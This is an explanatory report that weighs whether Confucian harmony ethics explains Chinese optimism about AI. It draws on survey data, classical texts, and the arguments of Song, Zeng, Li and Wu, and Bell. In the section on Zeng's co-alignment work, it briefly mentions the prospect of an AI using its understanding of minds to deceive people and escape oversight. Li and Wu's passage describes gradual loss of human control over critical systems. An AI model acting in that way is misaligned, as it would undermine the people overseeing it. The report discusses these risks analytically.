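# Confucian harmony ethics as an explanation of Chinese views on AI catastrophe

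## Harmony in Confucian thought and the optimism it is said to explain

Confucianism is the ethical and political tradition that began with Confucius, a teacher who lived in China in the sixth and fifth centuries BCE. Harmony (*he*, 和) is one of its central ideals. In opinion surveys, people in China are considerably more optimistic about artificial intelligence than people in the United States. Some writers argue that Confucian harmony ethics leads Chinese people to see AI as a partner rather than a rival, and so to fear AI catastrophe less. This report calls that claim the harmony explanation. "AI catastrophe" means human extinction, or a lasting loss of human control, caused by AI. It does not include job loss, surveillance or misinformation. Bing Song's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* gives one version of the claim, in which Daoism and Buddhism also shape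 Chinese attitudes.

### What the surveys measured

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) provides the clearest comparison. The online survey covered 48,340 people in 47 countries from November 2024 to mid-January 2025. Respondents rated how the benefits of AI compare to the risks "for you personally". In China, 69% answered that the benefits outweigh the risks at least slightly, compared with 35% in the United States and 42% across all countries. Only Nigeria had a higher figure than China, at 74%.

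The other often-cited figures come from the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the index, uses an Ipsos poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. Across those countries, 59% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% the year before. Agreement in China rose by nine points between 2022 and 2025. In Ipsos's 2024 poll, reported in the 2025 edition of the index, 83% agreed in China and 39% in the United States.

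Second-hand accounts of the AI Index differ, partly because they draw on different questions. The Washington Post opinion piece *Americans are down on AI. These two caricatures are to blame* (2026) reports that 84% of people in China and 38% in the United States say they are excited about AI. Those figures are within about a point of the shares who say AI does more good than harm, but a person can be excited about AI and still think it does more harm than good. Ipsos supplied its 2025 figures for China to Stanford, and they may not appear in Ipsos's own reports.

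Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* groups Americans with Canadians, Australians and Britons, who are also more nervous and less excited about AI than people elsewhere. So part of the gap between Chinese and American attitudes may come from a pessimism that English-speaking countries share, which Confucian thought would not explain.

None of these questions is about catastrophe. University of Melbourne researchers showed respondents a list of thirteen possible harms, which included cybersecurity risks, job loss, misinformation, bias and environmental damage, but not extinction or loss of control. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four subjects: generative AI, AI for medical diagnosis and treatment, AI for hiring and promotion, or AI in general. So roughly three in four people weighed the benefits and risks of a particular kind of product. A respondent's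 view that a diagnostic tool does more good than harm does not show whether they think a future system might escape human control.

Among Chinese respondents, 67% reported moderate or high concern about the thirteen ordinary harms, even though this was the lowest share in any of the 47 countries. China and the United States differ more over benefits than risks. On a five-point scale, expected benefits averaged 3.7 in China and 3.1 in the United States, while perceived risks averaged 3.1 and 3.4. A good explanation of the gap would have to account for why people in China expect so much good from AI, but the harmony explanation is mainly about why they would expect less harm.

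The University of Melbourne and KPMG also have comparable scores from 2022, and the change since then is hard to explain by a cause as old as Confucian thought. The averages below cover AI in general, AI in healthcare and AI in hiring, the three subjects common to both years.

| Average score | China 2022 | China 2024 | US 2022 | US 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about AI | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
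| Concern about specific risks | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Belief that benefits outweigh risks | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The two countries already differed over the balance of benefits and risks in 2022. They did not differ in worry. That gap opened afterwards, mostly because Americans became more worried, and Confucian tradition presumably did not change much in two years. A defender of the harmony explanation could answer that the tradition shapes how people take alarming news about AI, and that ordinary people heard little such news before ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. This is possible. But then the news is doing a good part of the explaining. (The two years' samples consist of different people, so a few tenths of a point cannot carry too much weight either way.)

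Other countries do not fit the pattern the explanation would suggest either. In South Korea, Singapore and Japan, which share much of the Confucian inheritance, 49%, 47% and 41% of people think the benefits outweigh the risks. The figures are similar in Norway (45%) and Spain (44%), and higher in Nigeria (74%) and Egypt (61%), which have no significant Confucian tradition. Countries differ in many ways at once, so other factors could be hiding a real effect of Confucian ideas in Japan. Still, a Confucian heritage does not seem to be the main thing that separates optimistic countries from pessimistic ones.

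The Chinese sample was more urban than the country as a whole, 76% of its members had a university degree, and 10% were over 65, compared with 17% in population statistics. The differences between countries remained when the researchers controlled for age and education. The gap between China and the United States is therefore probably real, but the true figure for China as a whole may be quite different from 69%.

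### Harmony and sameness

Confucian harmony (*he*) requires that people or things differ, whereas "harmony" in everyday English suggests that everybody agrees. In the *Analects*, a collection of sayings that Confucius's followers compiled, the exemplary person (*junzi*) harmonizes with others without being the same as them, while the petty person is the same as others without harmonizing with them (13.23). The saying contrasts *he* with sameness, *tong* (同), but doesn't explain how they differ.

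A conversation in the *Zuozhuan*, a narrative history from around the fourth century BCE, explains the difference between harmony and sameness. The Duke of Qi remarks that Liangqiu Ju, a favourite of his, is the only man in harmony with him. His minister Yan Ying replies that Ju is merely the same (*tong*) as the duke. (The translation in *Like mixing water with water* (2009), a teacher's post about the difference between a minister and a toady, uses "conformity" for *tong*.) When the duke asks whether the two are really different, Yan Ying compares harmony to a soup.

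In the version in *Mixing water with water* (2013), the cook uses water, fire, jerky, mincemeat, salt and plum vinegar to cook fish and meat over firewood. The cook's skill lies in "compensating for what is insufficient and diminishing what is too strong", such as by adding salt or vinegar to a flat broth or toning down a flavour that drowns out the others. Eating the dish calms the gentleman's heart. The dish is good because the ingredients remain distinct and each contributes at the right strength.

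Yan Ying then applies the comparison to government. When the duke approves a plan that is sound overall but has a flaw, a minister who is in harmony with him points out the flaw, which improves the plan. When the duke rejects a plan that has something good in it, the same minister points out the good part so that the duke doesn't discard it. Ju simply approves whatever the duke approves and rejects whatever he rejects. Yan Ying says this is like seasoning water with more water, which nobody would want to eat, or playing a single note on a stringed instrument, which nobody would want to listen to.

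Yan Ying's soup needs a cook to balance the salt, vinegar and fire, and the fire will ruin the dish if no one watches it. So the passage gives no reason to think that different things will fit together if people leave them alone. The comparison also leaves open what role people would have in a harmony of humans and AI. If people are the cook, harmony with AI is a form of control, in which they decide how much AI to add and when to turn down the heat. If they are among the ingredients, AI may temper them as much as they temper it, which is closer to what "partner" suggests. Someone who takes Yan Ying seriously could accept either reading, and the two point towards rather different policies.

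The philosopher Chenyang Li has done much to recover this older sense of the word for English-language readers. *The Confucian Philosophy of Harmony* (2014) treats harmony as a process in which parties who differ come into tension, then coordinate, changing and growing as they do. The process never ends, because new tensions arise. Li traces the word to music, where it referred to sounds that respond to one another. On his account, a society in which nobody objects to anything would lack harmony, and so would an exchange between a person and a chatbot that agreed with everything the person typed.

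Wong (2025), in *The Moral Beauty of Harmony in Music, Soup, Society, and State*, likewise argues that disagreement can be part of harmony, and compares *he* with the Greek idea of the contest, or *agon*. Wong emphasizes accommodation, as well as ritual and music, which are central to the Confucian conception. In *Analects* 1.12, a disciple praises harmony as the most valuable thing in the practice of ritual, but warns that pursuing harmony for its own sake, without ritual to regulate it, does not work. Ritual, or *li* (禮), here ranges from funerals and ancestor worship to court protocol and good manners.

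Modern Chinese texts on politics and technology mostly use the compound *hexie* (和谐) for harmony. It contains the older word *he* (和), but writers who use it may not have in mind the classical comparison of harmony to a soup.

### Persons, families and the place of humanity

Harmony is especially important in Confucian ethics because of what the tradition takes a person to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Ethics* explains that being a particular person's child or parent can be part of one's very identity, and that people reach their fullest personhood in relationships of mutual care and respect. *Is Confucianism Compatible with Care Ethics?* borrows a phrase from the philosopher Roger Ames and calls the Confucian self "irreducibly interpersonal". On this view, no one is a complete individual before entering into relations with others, so people whose relations go badly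 are worse off *as persons*.

The idea is not unique to China. Metz and Miller, in *Relational Ethics*, write that white male moral philosophers in the West have tended to treat freedom or happiness as the most basic value, while philosophers outside that group have more often chosen care, community or harmony. This is a problem for the harmony explanation if it rests only on the relational person, because many other societies would then have the same reason to be relaxed about AI.

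Confucian ethics also ranks relationships by priority. The best-known illustration is a story in the *Analects* (13.18). A governor tells Confucius about a man so upright that he reported his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that in his village the upright act differently, with fathers covering up for their sons and sons for their fathers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this principle as "care with distinctions", meaning that people owe more to their parents than to neighbours, and more to neighbours than to strangers. The Mohists, an early rival school, objected that care should be impartial. Mencius, the most influential Confucian after Confucius, defended the distinctions and described three grades of concern (7A45): affection for kin, humaneness towards people in general, and a sparing, considerate attitude towards other creatures and things.

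AI has no obvious place in this scheme. The five basic relations on the classical list are parent and child, ruler and minister, husband and wife, elder and younger, and friends. Each has its own duties, and none involves a machine. A Confucian could extend the list to admit AI as a friend or an assistant, but could just as well put it in the outermost grade with creatures and things, where it would deserve careful use and nothing like the loyalty owed to a brother. The idea of the relational person therefore supports treating AI as a partner only with an extra premise, that AI is the kind of thing with which people can have the right kind of relation, and the classical texts do not supply it.

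Confucian harmony is set within a larger triad of heaven, earth and humanity. Song traces the triad to the *Book of Changes* (*I Ching*), an ancient classic that both Confucians and Daoists drew on. In this view, the three are the basic constituents of the universe, and people flourish when they keep in step with heaven and earth, for instance by living according to the seasons. According to the *Doctrine of the Mean*, a short Confucian text that was originally a chapter of the *Classic of Rites*, heaven and earth take their proper places and all things thrive when people achieve balance and harmony. It also says that a person of complete sincerity can help heaven and earth nourish things, and so form a triad with them.

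Writers on AI often cite the triad as evidence of non-anthropocentrism, the view that human beings are not set above or apart from the rest of the world. They reason that if humanity never held the top position, it loses nothing when something more intelligent arrives. The texts support this up to a point, since human beings in the triad depend on heaven and earth and cannot do as they please with them. But human beings are also one of only three members, while animals, rivers and tools are not separate members, and only human beings are charged with assisting heaven and earth. The triad can therefore be read as a lesson in modesty or as a statement of humanity's special responsibility. An AI that threatened to take over that responsibility would seem more troubling on the second reading.

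### Three things that "harmony with AI" can mean

A writer who refers to "humans and AI in harmony" may be describing how people see AI, as a partner or companion. The writer may instead be predicting how AI will behave, for example that very capable systems will turn out to be cooperative, or recommending that developers, users and governments aim for a harmonious relation. Writers easily shift between these meanings because the same Chinese or English words can express all three.

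The difference matters because fear depends on what people expect to happen, and recommending something does not imply expecting it. Most classical statements about harmony are recommendations. Yan Ying, for example, urged harmony on the duke because the duke lacked it and had mistaken flattery for it. Similarly, someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity has an excellent reason to recommend harmony between humans and AI, and perhaps a more urgent one than someone who thinks AI is harmless. A call for harmony therefore doesn't show how much its author fears AI, let alone how much the public does.

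A prediction can lower fear only in people who believe it. A philosopher in Beijing may be right to argue that a superintelligent machine would be benevolent, but the argument won't change the survey answers of a shopkeeper in Chengdu who has never come across it. The harmony explanation therefore depends on how widely people in China share the belief that advanced AI will cooperate with human beings, since a widespread belief would reduce fear even if it were false.

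The descriptive claim, that people in China see AI as a partner, could explain low fear directly if it is true, since people are usually less afraid of partners than of rivals. But partners sometimes turn on each other, and a person could regard AI as a partner today and still worry about what it will do once it is much more powerful. The attitude also might not come from Confucianism. People might call AI a partner because they expect it to be useful. According to Stanford HAI, 78% of respondents in China expect AI to reduce the time it takes them to get things done, compared with 56% worldwide.

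The harmony explanation holds only if several things are true. People in China have to hold Confucian ideas about harmony more strongly than Americans hold anything comparable, though they need not know the texts or use the word "Confucian". They have to apply those ideas to AI, and come to see it as a partner or expect it to behave like one. This has to make them less afraid of catastrophe in particular, and by enough to matter. The surveys of benefits and risks do not measure any of these steps. Their results are as consistent with the harmony explanation as with the view that people in China like useful products and have not thought much about extinction. Surveys about extinction are a better test, especially when the same respondents also say whether they expect or want harmony with AI. If the explanation is right, the people in China who most see AI as a partner should, other things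 being equal, be the least afraid of catastrophe.

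## The case that harmony ethics makes AI a partner

Short versions of the harmony explanation have appeared for years. *Who Will Win Practical Artificial Intelligence?* (2017), a paper about AI engineering in China, predicts that human and artificial intelligence could coexist there "with neither replacing the other" because of thousands of years of Confucian teaching about harmony and the golden mean (avoiding extremes). The World Economic Forum's *Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?* (2021) contrasts a "utopian Chinese vision" of robots as pets and companions with the rebellious machines of Western films such as *Blade Runner* and *The Matrix*.

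Bing Song gives much fuller reasons. She directs the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, a research institution that began bringing Chinese philosophers and AI scientists together for discussions in late 2017. Those discussions led to a Chinese-language book, which Song edited. The institute's press release, *Intelligence and Wisdom*, lists 17 contributors to the book, who are probably most of the people Song means by "Chinese philosophers". Their outlooks differ. Zhao Tingyang warns in the title of his chapter that the infinite advance of technology may be a dangerous gamble, while the computer scientist Yi Zeng writes about building a harmonious society of humans and AI.

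Song wants to explain why there has been "much less panic in China than in the West" about existential risk from AI. She hedges her explanation, calling non-anthropocentrism "probably" a cause and openness to change a "likely" one, and saying that only "some" scholars have begun to think of AI as a companion. She also credits Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism together, and remarks that Confucian scholars seem to be the most alarmed. So she could be right about Chinese philosophy as a whole even if Confucian harmony contributed rather little.

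### Living with more capable beings

Song mainly argues that none of the three traditions treats humans as supreme or as competing with nature. Buddhism goes furthest, teaching that all sentient beings are equal. She adds that people have always lived with other forms of existence that surpass them in some ways. Daoist teaching describes many immortals with powers that ordinary people lack, and to a Daoist, AI "could be just another form of super-being".

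This challenges a common argument for expecting catastrophe, which holds that humans control the fate of gorillas because humans are more intelligent, so a more intelligent machine would control the fate of humans. Someone who grew up with stories about powerful beings who mostly leave people alone, or help them, may see no reason to expect a struggle for dominance. Jan Krikke, writing in Asia Times after a second open letter called for a halt to work on superintelligence, goes further than Song. He writes that Chinese thinkers have traditionally regarded intelligence as continuous with the rest of nature, and so have not expected it to compete with humans.

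The immortals are a weaker precedent for AI than they first appear, though. In most Daoist stories they are former humans who reached their state through long practice, so their concerns are recognizably human. An AI's goals could instead be an accidental result of its training. The stories may well make it easier to imagine living with superior beings, but they are not evidence about how AI will behave.

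Non-anthropocentrism could make people less upset by the thought that humans are no longer the most intelligent beings on Earth, but it is less clear why it would make them less upset by the thought of everyone dying. A person who doesn't believe that humans rank above other creatures can still want their children to survive.

The philosopher Chenyang Li is a strong example of the first kind of calm. According to *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* (Di Toro, 2026), Li writes that AI means "the end of humanity in an important sense", because people will lose the special status they have claimed. Many people would call this a catastrophe, but Li is not very troubled by it. He suggests that, from a Daoist point of view, humans may turn out not to be so distinctive, and their future may lie in merging with advanced AI, which could extend human existence into new territory. A survey question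 about how *likely* AI is to end humanity would not capture this attitude, and researchers might count Li as a pessimist based on his answer.

Some of the same scholars argue that AI could have a place in the moral order. Zhang Zai, an eleventh-century Confucian, wrote that all people are his brothers and sisters and "all things are my companions". The title of Yao Zhongqiu's chapter in the Berggruen volume adapts Zhang's phrase, replacing "things" with artificial intelligence. According to Di Toro, Li argues that Confucianism has "more room to accommodate and embrace AI beings as moral agents" because it teaches graded love. Under an ethics of degrees, AI could start on the outer edge and move inwards as it earned trust, whereas an ethics in which every member counts equally must either include AI fully or exclude it.

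Li's argument partly supplies the premise that the classical texts leave out, that people can have the right kind of relation with AI. But it shows only that Confucians *could* include AI in such relations. Zhang's "things" did not reply or make plans, and he did not have to consider what to do about a companion that might overpower him.

Song herself limits the argument in two ways. She writes that the human-centred outlook is still prevalent in rapidly industrializing China, which makes non-anthropocentrism an awkward explanation of what people there think today. She also notes that AI is not a natural development, so respect for the unity of humans and nature implies that people should guide AI and sometimes suppress it. She says many philosophers in China have been advocating this. The same teaching can therefore support either welcoming AI or restricting it, depending on whether one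 counts AI as part of nature.

One of Song's reasons is a factual judgment that has little to do with culture. Many Chinese philosophers, she writes, "are simply not convinced" that machine intelligence will exceed that of humans. Anyone who holds that view can be calm without harmony ethics, and plenty of Western sceptics have been calm for the same reason. The view also fits badly with the point about immortals, which matters only if AI does become more capable than people. Song's philosophers held their discussions before ChatGPT existed. If their calm came mainly from doubts about machine intelligence, their worry should have grown as AI improved, whatever they thought about heaven and earth.

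### Accepting change and trusting people to steer it

Song's second reason is that Chinese culture is unusually accepting of uncertainty and change. She traces this to the *I Ching*, which teaches that constant change is the basic condition of the universe. Confucians learned from it that people should anticipate and manage change, while Daoists learned that people should adapt to circumstances. Song also cites the Buddhist doctrine that everything people perceive is impermanent. She quotes Richard Wilhelm, a German missionary who translated the *I Ching*: "There is no situation without a way out."

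This could plausibly explain why people accept a new technology calmly. If AI abolishes an occupation, someone who expects the world to keep changing may look for another job sooner, and complain less, than someone who expected the old one to last for life. But Wilhelm's sentence is true only of situations that somebody survives. Human extinction would leave nobody to adapt, and a permanent loss of control would leave people few ways to do so. Openness to change therefore suits the ordinary harms of AI much better than catastrophe. If it does reduce fear of catastrophe, it may do so by encouraging people to treat an irreversible event as reversible.

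The third reason is self-cultivation. In Song's account, all three traditions hold that a good society begins with individuals who restrain and examine themselves. Many Chinese philosophers conclude that people should look inward when they think about AI, since humans "may be the crux of the problem" and cannot create morally sound AI unless they are ethically responsible themselves. This shifts attention from the AI's possible motives to those of its makers. It can be reassuring, because people have more influence over their own conduct than over the motives of a superintelligence. But the reassurance depends on whether people improve, and Song ends by urging readers to give up zero-sum competition and "unbridled individualism", which suggests she does not think they have done so yet.

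Krikke reaches a similar position through an argument about institutions. He attributes the lack of alarm in China to "confidence in human stewardship", the belief that the institutions that managed industrialization can also manage AI. He says Western fear reflects a loss of faith in people's ability to steer, while Chinese calm reflects trust in the social system's ability to coordinate.

Trust in institutions is a different cause from harmony, though Krikke presents both as parts of one civilization. A person might trust the government to control AI because it built high-speed railways, without having any view about heaven, earth and humanity. That person would be relying on control, so they would presumably worry more if they learned that officials could not control the most advanced systems.

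*China's cultural advantage in the AI age* (Asia Times, 2025) also treats control as central. It predicts that once AI is generally superior to humans, East Asian societies will frame the problem of controlling it in the terms of Confucius rather than John Locke, the English philosopher of individual rights. They will ask how to make sure that "the machine serves the long-term flourishing of the whole", rather than how to preserve individual freedom against it. The Confucian question is just as hard, and perhaps harder, because somebody has to decide what the flourishing of the whole consists of. A society that asks it could be as frightened of getting the answer wrong as one that asks the Lockean question.

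### Harmony as something people have to earn

Yi Zeng has done more than anyone else to turn harmony into a programme for AI. He is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the lead drafter of the 2019 Beijing AI Principles. In his lecture slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng sorts long-term views of AI into tools, partners, and competitors or enemies. He writes "Most Countries in Western Society" next to the last category. CGTN (2024), the Chinese state broadcaster's international service, describes the scheme as a triangle, with AI as a tool at the top, a quasi-member of society on the left and an enemy on the right.

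The slide generalizes broadly about cultures and cites no survey. Zeng is more modest in the interview that accompanied the triangle. In the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *What Lies Ahead As We Embrace AI?* (2024), he says that people in different cultures perceive AI differently, that AI will remain a tool in the short term, and that it *could* become a quasi-member of society in the long run. The article's example of the quasi-member idea is Japanese. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's 2017 ethical guidelines state that AI must follow the same rules as the Society's human members to become a member or quasi-member of society.

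Zeng calls the relation he hopes for "optimizing symbiosis" (优化共生), meaning coexistence that benefits both sides. On another slide he traces this idea to Confucian harmony and lists the relations that harmony covers, from the self, the family and governments to races, countries and finally humans and AI. The list follows the Confucian habit of extending concern outwards from the closest people. The same slide also cites *wa*, the Japanese ideal of harmony within a group, and *ubuntu*, the African idea that a person exists through other people. Zeng evidently does not think that symbiosis depends on a uniquely Chinese inheritance, so his version is harder to use to explain why China differs from other countries.

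He borrows a theory of moral development from Wang Yangming (1472–1529), a Confucian who taught that people have an innate knowledge of right and wrong. Wang summed up his teaching in four sentences: the substance of the mind is neither good nor evil; good and evil appear when intentions form; conscience is the knowledge of good and evil; and acting on that knowledge means doing good and getting rid of evil.

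Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, apply this teaching to AI training. An untrained model contains neither good nor evil, and training on human data puts both in. Developers then use human feedback to try to teach the model to know good from evil, which corresponds to Wang's third sentence. Zeng and colleagues think this fails with current systems because knowing requires understanding, understanding requires thinking, and thinking requires a self, which today's models lack. They propose that an AI first acquire a sense of itself and of how its actions affect others, then learn to infer what others think and feel, and finally come to care about others' interests as it does about its own. They compare the process to teaching a child, and want developers to begin while AI is still controllable.

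This applies Confucian self-cultivation to machines. In his slides, Zeng offers the *junzi*, the exemplary person of the *Analects*, as a model for future AI, alongside the Daoist "man of pure soul" and the Buddha. But the theory implies that developers have already put evil into today's models and have not yet found a way to remove it. Zeng and colleagues also warn that an AI that is good at reading other minds could use the skill to deceive people and escape oversight. They therefore want humans to keep the final decision and to set red lines that AI may not cross.

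*Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (Zeng, Lu and Sun, 2023) sets out what each side would owe the other. It defines "living" AI as artificial general intelligence, which would match humans in every cognitive ability, and superintelligence, which would surpass them. It counts today's systems as lifeless "machine intelligence". The partner in Zeng's scheme is therefore mostly a future being, and surveys about chatbots or diagnostic tools measure attitudes toward something he would still class as a tool.

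AI and humans have duties to each other. AI should match or exceed humans in empathy and altruism, obey the law, and neither harm humans nor stand by while they come to harm. If AI follows these and the other principles, it can become a "relatively safer partner". Humans should check the systems they build, respect AI's privacy where this does not endanger human safety, and treat AI as they would want AI to treat them. They should not threaten the survival of advanced AI as a group for their own benefit, unless it poses an extreme risk to human existence.

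In the principles, Zeng and his co-authors argue that superintelligence would probably surpass humans in empathy and altruism, since it would by definition surpass them in every cognitive ability. This confuses understanding what others feel with caring about it. A skilled fraudster can be very good at understanding people's feelings without caring about them. The 2025 paper's warning about deception is a better guide because it reflects the fact that the same understanding can be used to help people or to deceive them.

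Elsewhere the principles state that if humans cannot live in harmony with other existing forms of life, new and more intelligent forms are less likely to live in harmony with humans. A reader who accepted this would have reason to be *more* afraid of AI, given how people treat farm animals and wild habitats. According to the 2025 paper, there is "no guarantee" that superintelligence will live in harmony with humans, and a failure on either side means failure overall.

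In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues treat the hopeful and fearful sides of this work as complementary. Their constructive way of thinking starts from trust, aims at harmonious symbiosis and makes it possible to view AI as a partner. Their preventive way of thinking starts from distrust and sets limits that must hold even if the AI's own values fail. Roughly, the first concerns what a well-made AI would do, and the second protects people in case the AI is not well made.

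Zeng describes Chinese and Western perceptions of AI and recommends harmony, but he declines to predict it. He has also warned publicly of human extinction. His work shows that a scientist can draw on Confucian harmony sincerely and in detail without fearing catastrophe any less.

David Daokui Li, an economist at Tsinghua University, and his colleague Shuyu Wu combine the two attitudes even more sharply. Their *A Grand Global Collaboration* (2026) contrasts a Western "philosophy of conquest" with a classical Chinese philosophy of coexistence, based on harmony between heaven, earth and humanity. They believe AI is a new species that already has a form of consciousness, and they propose regular conventions at which humans would negotiate with it as an equal. They also call AI "what may be the gravest danger in history", worse than nuclear weapons or climate change. They fear that people will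 hand over power grids, military decisions and the flow of information one convenient step at a time, until they can no longer take them back.

Li and Wu want coexistence *because* they think AI is so dangerous, and they also want binding international bans on the riskiest technologies. Their claim that AI is already conscious rests on thin evidence, such as chatbots that praise users or refuse requests. Developers can train a system to do both without it having any experience. But that claim matters less here than the fact that Li and Wu are extremely worried about AI while seeing it as a fellow society with legitimate interests, which is about as far towards treating it as a partner as anyone goes.

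### Tools and partners in East Asia

If Confucian harmony makes people see AI as a partner, the effect should appear across the countries that share the tradition. *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics* (Gal 2019) compares China, Japan and South Korea on a spectrum from tool to partner, looking at government policy, academic thought, local practices and popular culture. Japan is nearest the partner end and South Korea nearest the tool end. China is in between, mainly because its policy is moving towards treating AI as a tool, while its local practices and culture include experiments with "physical and spiritual partnership".

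Heath (2020), in a summary of Gal's chapter for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reports that Chinese government and corporate views are close to South Korea's. Examples of the partner view in China's mixture include Zeng's early Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, a proposal to treat AI as a new species, and Xian'er, a robot Buddhist monk with more than a million social media followers. Another is XiaoIce, a chatbot that Microsoft modelled on a teenage girl. It had over 660 million users, who often saw it as a friend or a love interest.

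These examples show that many people in China enjoy treating AI as a companion, but they give much less evidence of why. Xian'er comes from Buddhism, not Confucianism, and XiaoIce is appealing at least partly because its designers wanted people to become attached to it. Confucian harmony is most visible in Zeng's principles, which have reached far fewer people.

South Korea is a difficult case for the harmony explanation. It has a strong Confucian heritage, but Gal puts it in the tool range because its policies establish a clear hierarchy of humans over machines. Under the ethics code of KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university, when several people are involved, an AI should follow the person with the highest priority or the closest relationship. This resembles the Confucian idea that people owe more to those who are closer to them, but here it determines whom a tool should obey.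 Confucian thought about rank and relationships can apparently support the tool view as easily as the partner view.

Gal explains Japan's friendliness to robots by Shinto and Buddhist beliefs that objects can have a spirit or a Buddha-nature, by popular cartoons such as *Astro Boy*, and by practical needs such as care for an ageing population. None of these is Confucian harmony. The order of the three countries on her spectrum also doesn't match their optimism about AI. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, Japan, which is nearest the partner end, was the least optimistic of the three and China by far the most. Three countries are too few to establish a pattern, and the survey came five years after Gal's chapter, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that seeing AI as a partner makes a society optimistic about it.

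Some more recent Chinese commentary still treats AI mainly as a tool. A March 2026 opinion article in China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, recommends defining AI as "a super tool, or a tool-like partner". It warns that without proper constraints AI could evolve into partners that resemble or even surpass humans, and so treats such partners as a risk of failing to govern AI.

### The explanation as a chain

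The reasons above come from different traditions and support different conclusions, so it helps to write the harmony explanation out as a series of claims, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. The tradition teaches harmony with non-human things.
2. People in China today hold that teaching.
3. They apply it to AI.
4. This lowers their fear of AI catastrophe.

The evidence for the first claim is textual. Zhang Zai's line about companions and the triad of heaven, earth and humanity both support it, but a few well-chosen lines are not enough. A defender needs to show that the teaching is central to the tradition and that it covers things people have made that may become more powerful than their makers. Because the explanation is about a difference between countries, a defender also needs to show that the Chinese teachings are stronger or have had more influence than Western ones about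 living in agreement with nature, such as those of the Stoics.

Testing the second claim requires surveys of ordinary people, since texts are of no use here. The questions should preferably not mention AI, and could ask whether humans stand above the rest of nature or whether keeping harmony matters more than winning. Researchers would have to ask Americans the same questions. Song's philosophers cannot represent the public, and her own remark about the human-centred outlook in industrializing China counts against the claim. If respondents had learned about harmony mainly from recent government campaigns, the campaigns would be the better explanation, even if they quoted Confucius.

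People who value harmony do not necessarily want harmony with AI. The third claim, that they do, is easy to overlook because it seems natural. In *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction* (2026), the political theorist Daniel Bell, who lives in China and contributed to the Berggruen volume, takes Confucian harmony to be about relations among human beings, starting with the family. He welcomes machines when they leave people more time for each other. A self-driving car is good because the passengers can talk. A robot that looks after an elderly parent is good if it frees the family to spend better time together, but Bell worries that the parent may become attached to the robot, and suggests that designers could make it ugly to reduce the risk.

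Bell firmly believes in harmony ethics but concludes that AI should not be a companion. To support the third claim, researchers would therefore have to measure how much people value harmony and whether the same people see AI as a partner, and find that those who value harmony more are more likely to see it that way. Large numbers of chatbot users would not be enough evidence, because lonely people in any country may befriend a chatbot.

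To test the last claim, researchers would have to compare fear of catastrophe between people who see AI as a partner and people who do not, controlling for differences such as AI use, trust in the government, and belief that AI can surpass humans. A better test would be an experiment in which researchers give a random half of respondents a short text presenting AI as a partner in the Confucian sense, give the others a neutral text, and then compare the two groups' fear of catastrophe.

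Zeng, Li and Wu are counterexamples to the last claim, and there are others outside China. *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, whose early signatories in 2025 included the Japanese neuroscientist Shunichi Amari, recommends symbiosis "rooted in the spirit of harmony" and says in the same passage that humanity faces an unprecedented threat from uncontrollable AI. These cases show that people can see AI as a partner and still fear catastrophe, so evidence that they hold the partner view is not evidence that they lack the fear. A few unusual people cannot refute a claim about averages, however, because experts who spend their careers on AI risk may worry for reasons that never reach the public.

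Even if all four claims are true, the effect of harmony on fear may be small, because it weakens at each step. Suppose valuing harmony has a correlation of 0.3 with seeing AI as a partner, which in turn has a correlation of −0.3 with fear of catastrophe. Both would be respectable results in survey research. If harmony affected fear only by this route, their correlation would be about −0.09, and differences in how much people valued harmony would account for less than 1% of the variation in fear within China. The gap in fear between China and the United States could still be larger than this suggests if the two countries differed enormously in how much their people valued harmony, which is another reason to ask Americans the same questions.

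## Confucian and other Chinese arguments for alarm and for human control

Song reports that many Chinese philosophers are deeply concerned that people will lose autonomy and that human life will lose its purpose. Confucians seem to be the most alarmed, because AI and robots are entering family life and elder care, where they threaten the bloodlines and family norms on which Confucianism rests. This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if Confucian ethics made people calm about AI.

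These fears come from the same idea that is supposed to make AI welcome, that relations with others make people who they are. If that is true, a machine that takes over one side of a relation also changes the person on the other side, and a machine that is very good company may do more damage than one that is merely useful. But these are not fears of extinction or of a lasting loss of human control, and a Confucian could dread care robots and still think superintelligence harmless.

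### Family care, learning and companion robots

The Confucian objection to care robots starts from *ren* (仁), or humaneness, the central virtue of the tradition. According to the *Analects* (1.2), its root is the way people treat their parents and elder brothers. Di Toro writes that people develop *ren* only in relation to others and through painstaking learning. Looking after an old father is therefore part of how his daughter becomes a good person, and she does not develop in this way if a robot does the work, however well.

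*Too Perfect to Be Like a Human?*, an article on emotional AI in health care, instead locates the problem in the robot, arguing that such systems can at best simulate feeling because they have no real emotions and no virtuous character. Better technology might one day answer that objection, but not the first, which concerns what happens to the daughter. The first objection has a practical weakness, though, because caring for a frail parent is exhausting, and a daughter who no longer has to lift her father out of bed may have more patience for talking to him. The robot's effect then depends on how the family uses the time it saves.

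Gan Chunsong, a philosopher at Peking University, has a similar worry about education. In Di Toro's account of Gan's 2019 essay, he argues that people learn to restrain their instincts and live by social rules through the joys and frustrations of their relationship with a teacher. He thinks AI cannot take part in this relationship emotionally, so education loses its social function when people entrust learning to machines. Gan doesn't reject AI, but he wants philosophers to work with scientists and to bring family affection and filial piety into their thinking about the future.

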